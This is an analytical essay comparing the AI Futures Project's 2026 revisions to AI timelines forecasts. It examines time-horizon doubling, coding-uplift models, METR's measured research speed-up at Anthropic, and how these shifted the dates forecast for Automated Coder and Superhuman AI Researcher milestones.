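The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In the first revision, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate for the doubling time of AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's updated measurements and new models that had stayed on the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from 3 years to 1 (at 80% success), after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

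Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the formula W = G × T accounts for nearly all of the change. Cutting the doubling time T by 27% shortens the wait from about 3.8 years to 2.8. Lowering the requirement G by 1.6 doublings removes about six more months at the new pace, which gives a date in spring 2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the shorter doubling time explains about a year of that.

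The second revision, in August, added two alternatives to extrapolating time horizons. These were company revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the time-horizon curve. The model combined the three methods using weights that each forecaster chose.

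They prefer uplift, and illustrate it with a model that has only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings

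At 5 months each, this takes 21 months and ends in May 2028, the published date. The other rows in the next table are illustrative, and each changes one input.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
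| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

A doubling time of 3.5 months is 1.0 doublings a year faster than the central case, and one of 8 months is 0.9 slower. Although these errors in the growth rate are nearly equal, the first brings the date forward by 6 months and the second delays it by 13, so the usual skew toward later dates remains even when the uncertainty is expressed in growth rates.

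The evidence for the doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues adjusted this to about 3.5 months because the newest model, Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought the pace was slower. If staff always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, the starting level is too high but the doubling time is unaffected.

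The starting level has become a serious problem, though, because the method subtracts one from the uplift. An uplift of 1.2 is 15% higher than one of 1.04, but after the subtraction it is five times as large, which changes the forecast by nearly a year. Those two figures are the ends of the range in a METR study of programmers, and METR thought the results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The required uplift matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The method was meant to have this advantage over time horizons, where the forecasters' requirements differed by a factor of more than 40.

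All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But they acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing the uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

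Their overall forecasts in August, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90th percentile wait divided by median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2.9 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 10 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 13 |

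The three forecasters use the same model and know the same evidence. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other and their medians within about two years, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. There are no data for the late dates, and each forecast there depends on how much the forecaster distrusts the model.

### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic led to the third revision. METR's figures were a twofold acceleration, with about 80% of it due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone by taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

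They now forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone that comes after the Automated Coder. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect it in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had earlier given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
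|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

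The first method keeps the existing parameter distributions and discards every simulation that conflicts with METR's estimate. This preserves the correlations between parameters, because each surviving simulation has a combination of returns, automation and difficulty that could have produced what METR observed. But with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than one simulation in 25 survives, so the result depends on an extreme part of distributions that were largely guesswork. The result also depends on what other conditions the forecaster sets. Adding the condition that the speed-up was 1.2-fold in May gave later dates, because it implies slower growth than most of the surviving simulations had.

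The filter also uses the 1.7 as if it were exact. With METR's range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for the total acceleration and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. At the bottom of that range, the August forecasts would need little revision.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, repeats the earlier argument about experimental compute and adds an objection about the next milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Lifland and colleagues give this milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. People with long timelines usually argue that reaching it depends on work outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's report measured the formula's speed of progress, not the size of the gap, and has no evidence on that point, so it should not change their minds.

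Other commentators revised their forecasts after the same report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many others remain sceptical. Because these revisions respond to one report about one company, they shouldn't count as separate evidence for early dates.

### The forecasts side by side

The next table leaves out Whitfill and colleagues' projections, which apply a single trend return to different compute paths. "AC" stands for Automated Coder. Where an entry has three dates, they are the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile.

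| Forecast | Where the return enters | Uncertainty in that term | Compute growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Within the compute requirement | Wide range of requirements | Projected, with algorithmic progress added | Median 2050 |
| Direct Approach | Exponent linking loss to compute | Mostly in the lognormal slowdown factor | Spending growth is a separate input | Depends on the user's inputs |
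| AI Futures Model, December 2025 (Lifland) | Doubling time of the horizon | Median 5.5 months, plus a parameter for the curve | Projected path that slows | AC: 2027.5, 2032.5, 2085 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 1/v | Triangular from 1.5 to 4.2, drawn independently | One fixed path that slows | 99% automation: median 2032 |
| Three-input uplift model, August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | None, 5 months | Not modelled | AC: May 2028 |
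| AI Futures Model, August 2026 (Lifland) | Uplift, revenue and horizon trends | Weighted mixture of the three | Projected path that slows | AC: June 2027, January 2030, October 2070 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November 2026 | Whatever fits the observed speed-up | Simulations that survive the filter | Projected path that slows | Superhuman AI Researcher: median February 2027 |

The dates are for different milestones, so they are not directly comparable. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the shift between August and November is larger than it looks.

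### How the forecasts compare with 2026

None of these milestones has arrived, so data from 2026 can test only the rates forecasters assumed. The cleanest test is a forecast of the time horizon. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the forecast much too conservative because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

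The increase from 5 to 12 hours is 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings that Cotra had expected by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. However, the measurement of Opus 4.6 was less certain than the forecast it was supposed to test. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, while Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were only 1.4 doublings apart. METR also can't settle whether Cotra's median of 24 hours was right, because it can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

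Lifland's median doubling time in December 2025 was 5.5 months, longer than the 4.3 months in METR's updated data for models since 2023. A forecast with an error of that size overestimates the wait by about 28%, close to the 27% spread between model families used in the earlier examples.

The speed-up at Anthropic is the most informative result so far for the AI Futures Model as a whole. Events with a probability below 4% sometimes happen, but this one suggests that the distribution was too narrow on the fast side or centred in the wrong place. Lifland's December forecast shows the same pattern, although the evidence there is a change of opinion and not yet an outcome. The forecast gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, and less than a year later Lifland considered it likely that an even more capable system would arrive in 2027.

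Kwa thought testing the simple model against earlier years was probably not feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. Anthropic's 1.7-fold speed-up allows a rough check. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year in Kwa's model, so if compute growth is unchanged, algorithmic progress must be 2.1 times as fast to produce that speed-up. Research output depends on L / (1 − f) raised to the power α, where f is the share of the work that AI does. The middle of Kwa's ranges puts α at about 0.21. For automation alone to raise output 2.1-fold, 1 / (1 − f) must then be about 33, so AI must do 97% of the work. At Kwa's highest α, the share is 88%.

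Kwa's range for January 2026 was 25% to 50%. A rise from there to 88% or more by October would be far faster than the model's median path, which doesn't reach 99% until 2032. Either research labour matters more than Kwa assumed or, as Tadepalli argues, extra experimental compute caused much of the rise. In the first case, the model's dates would move earlier. In the second, the recent pace would last only as long as companies can keep increasing the compute they use for experiments.

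No result from 2026 directly tests the late percentiles of a timeline forecast. Faster progress this year makes a date like 2070 less likely, but a forecaster who gave that date a 10% chance because progress might stall in the 2030s still has no evidence about that decade.
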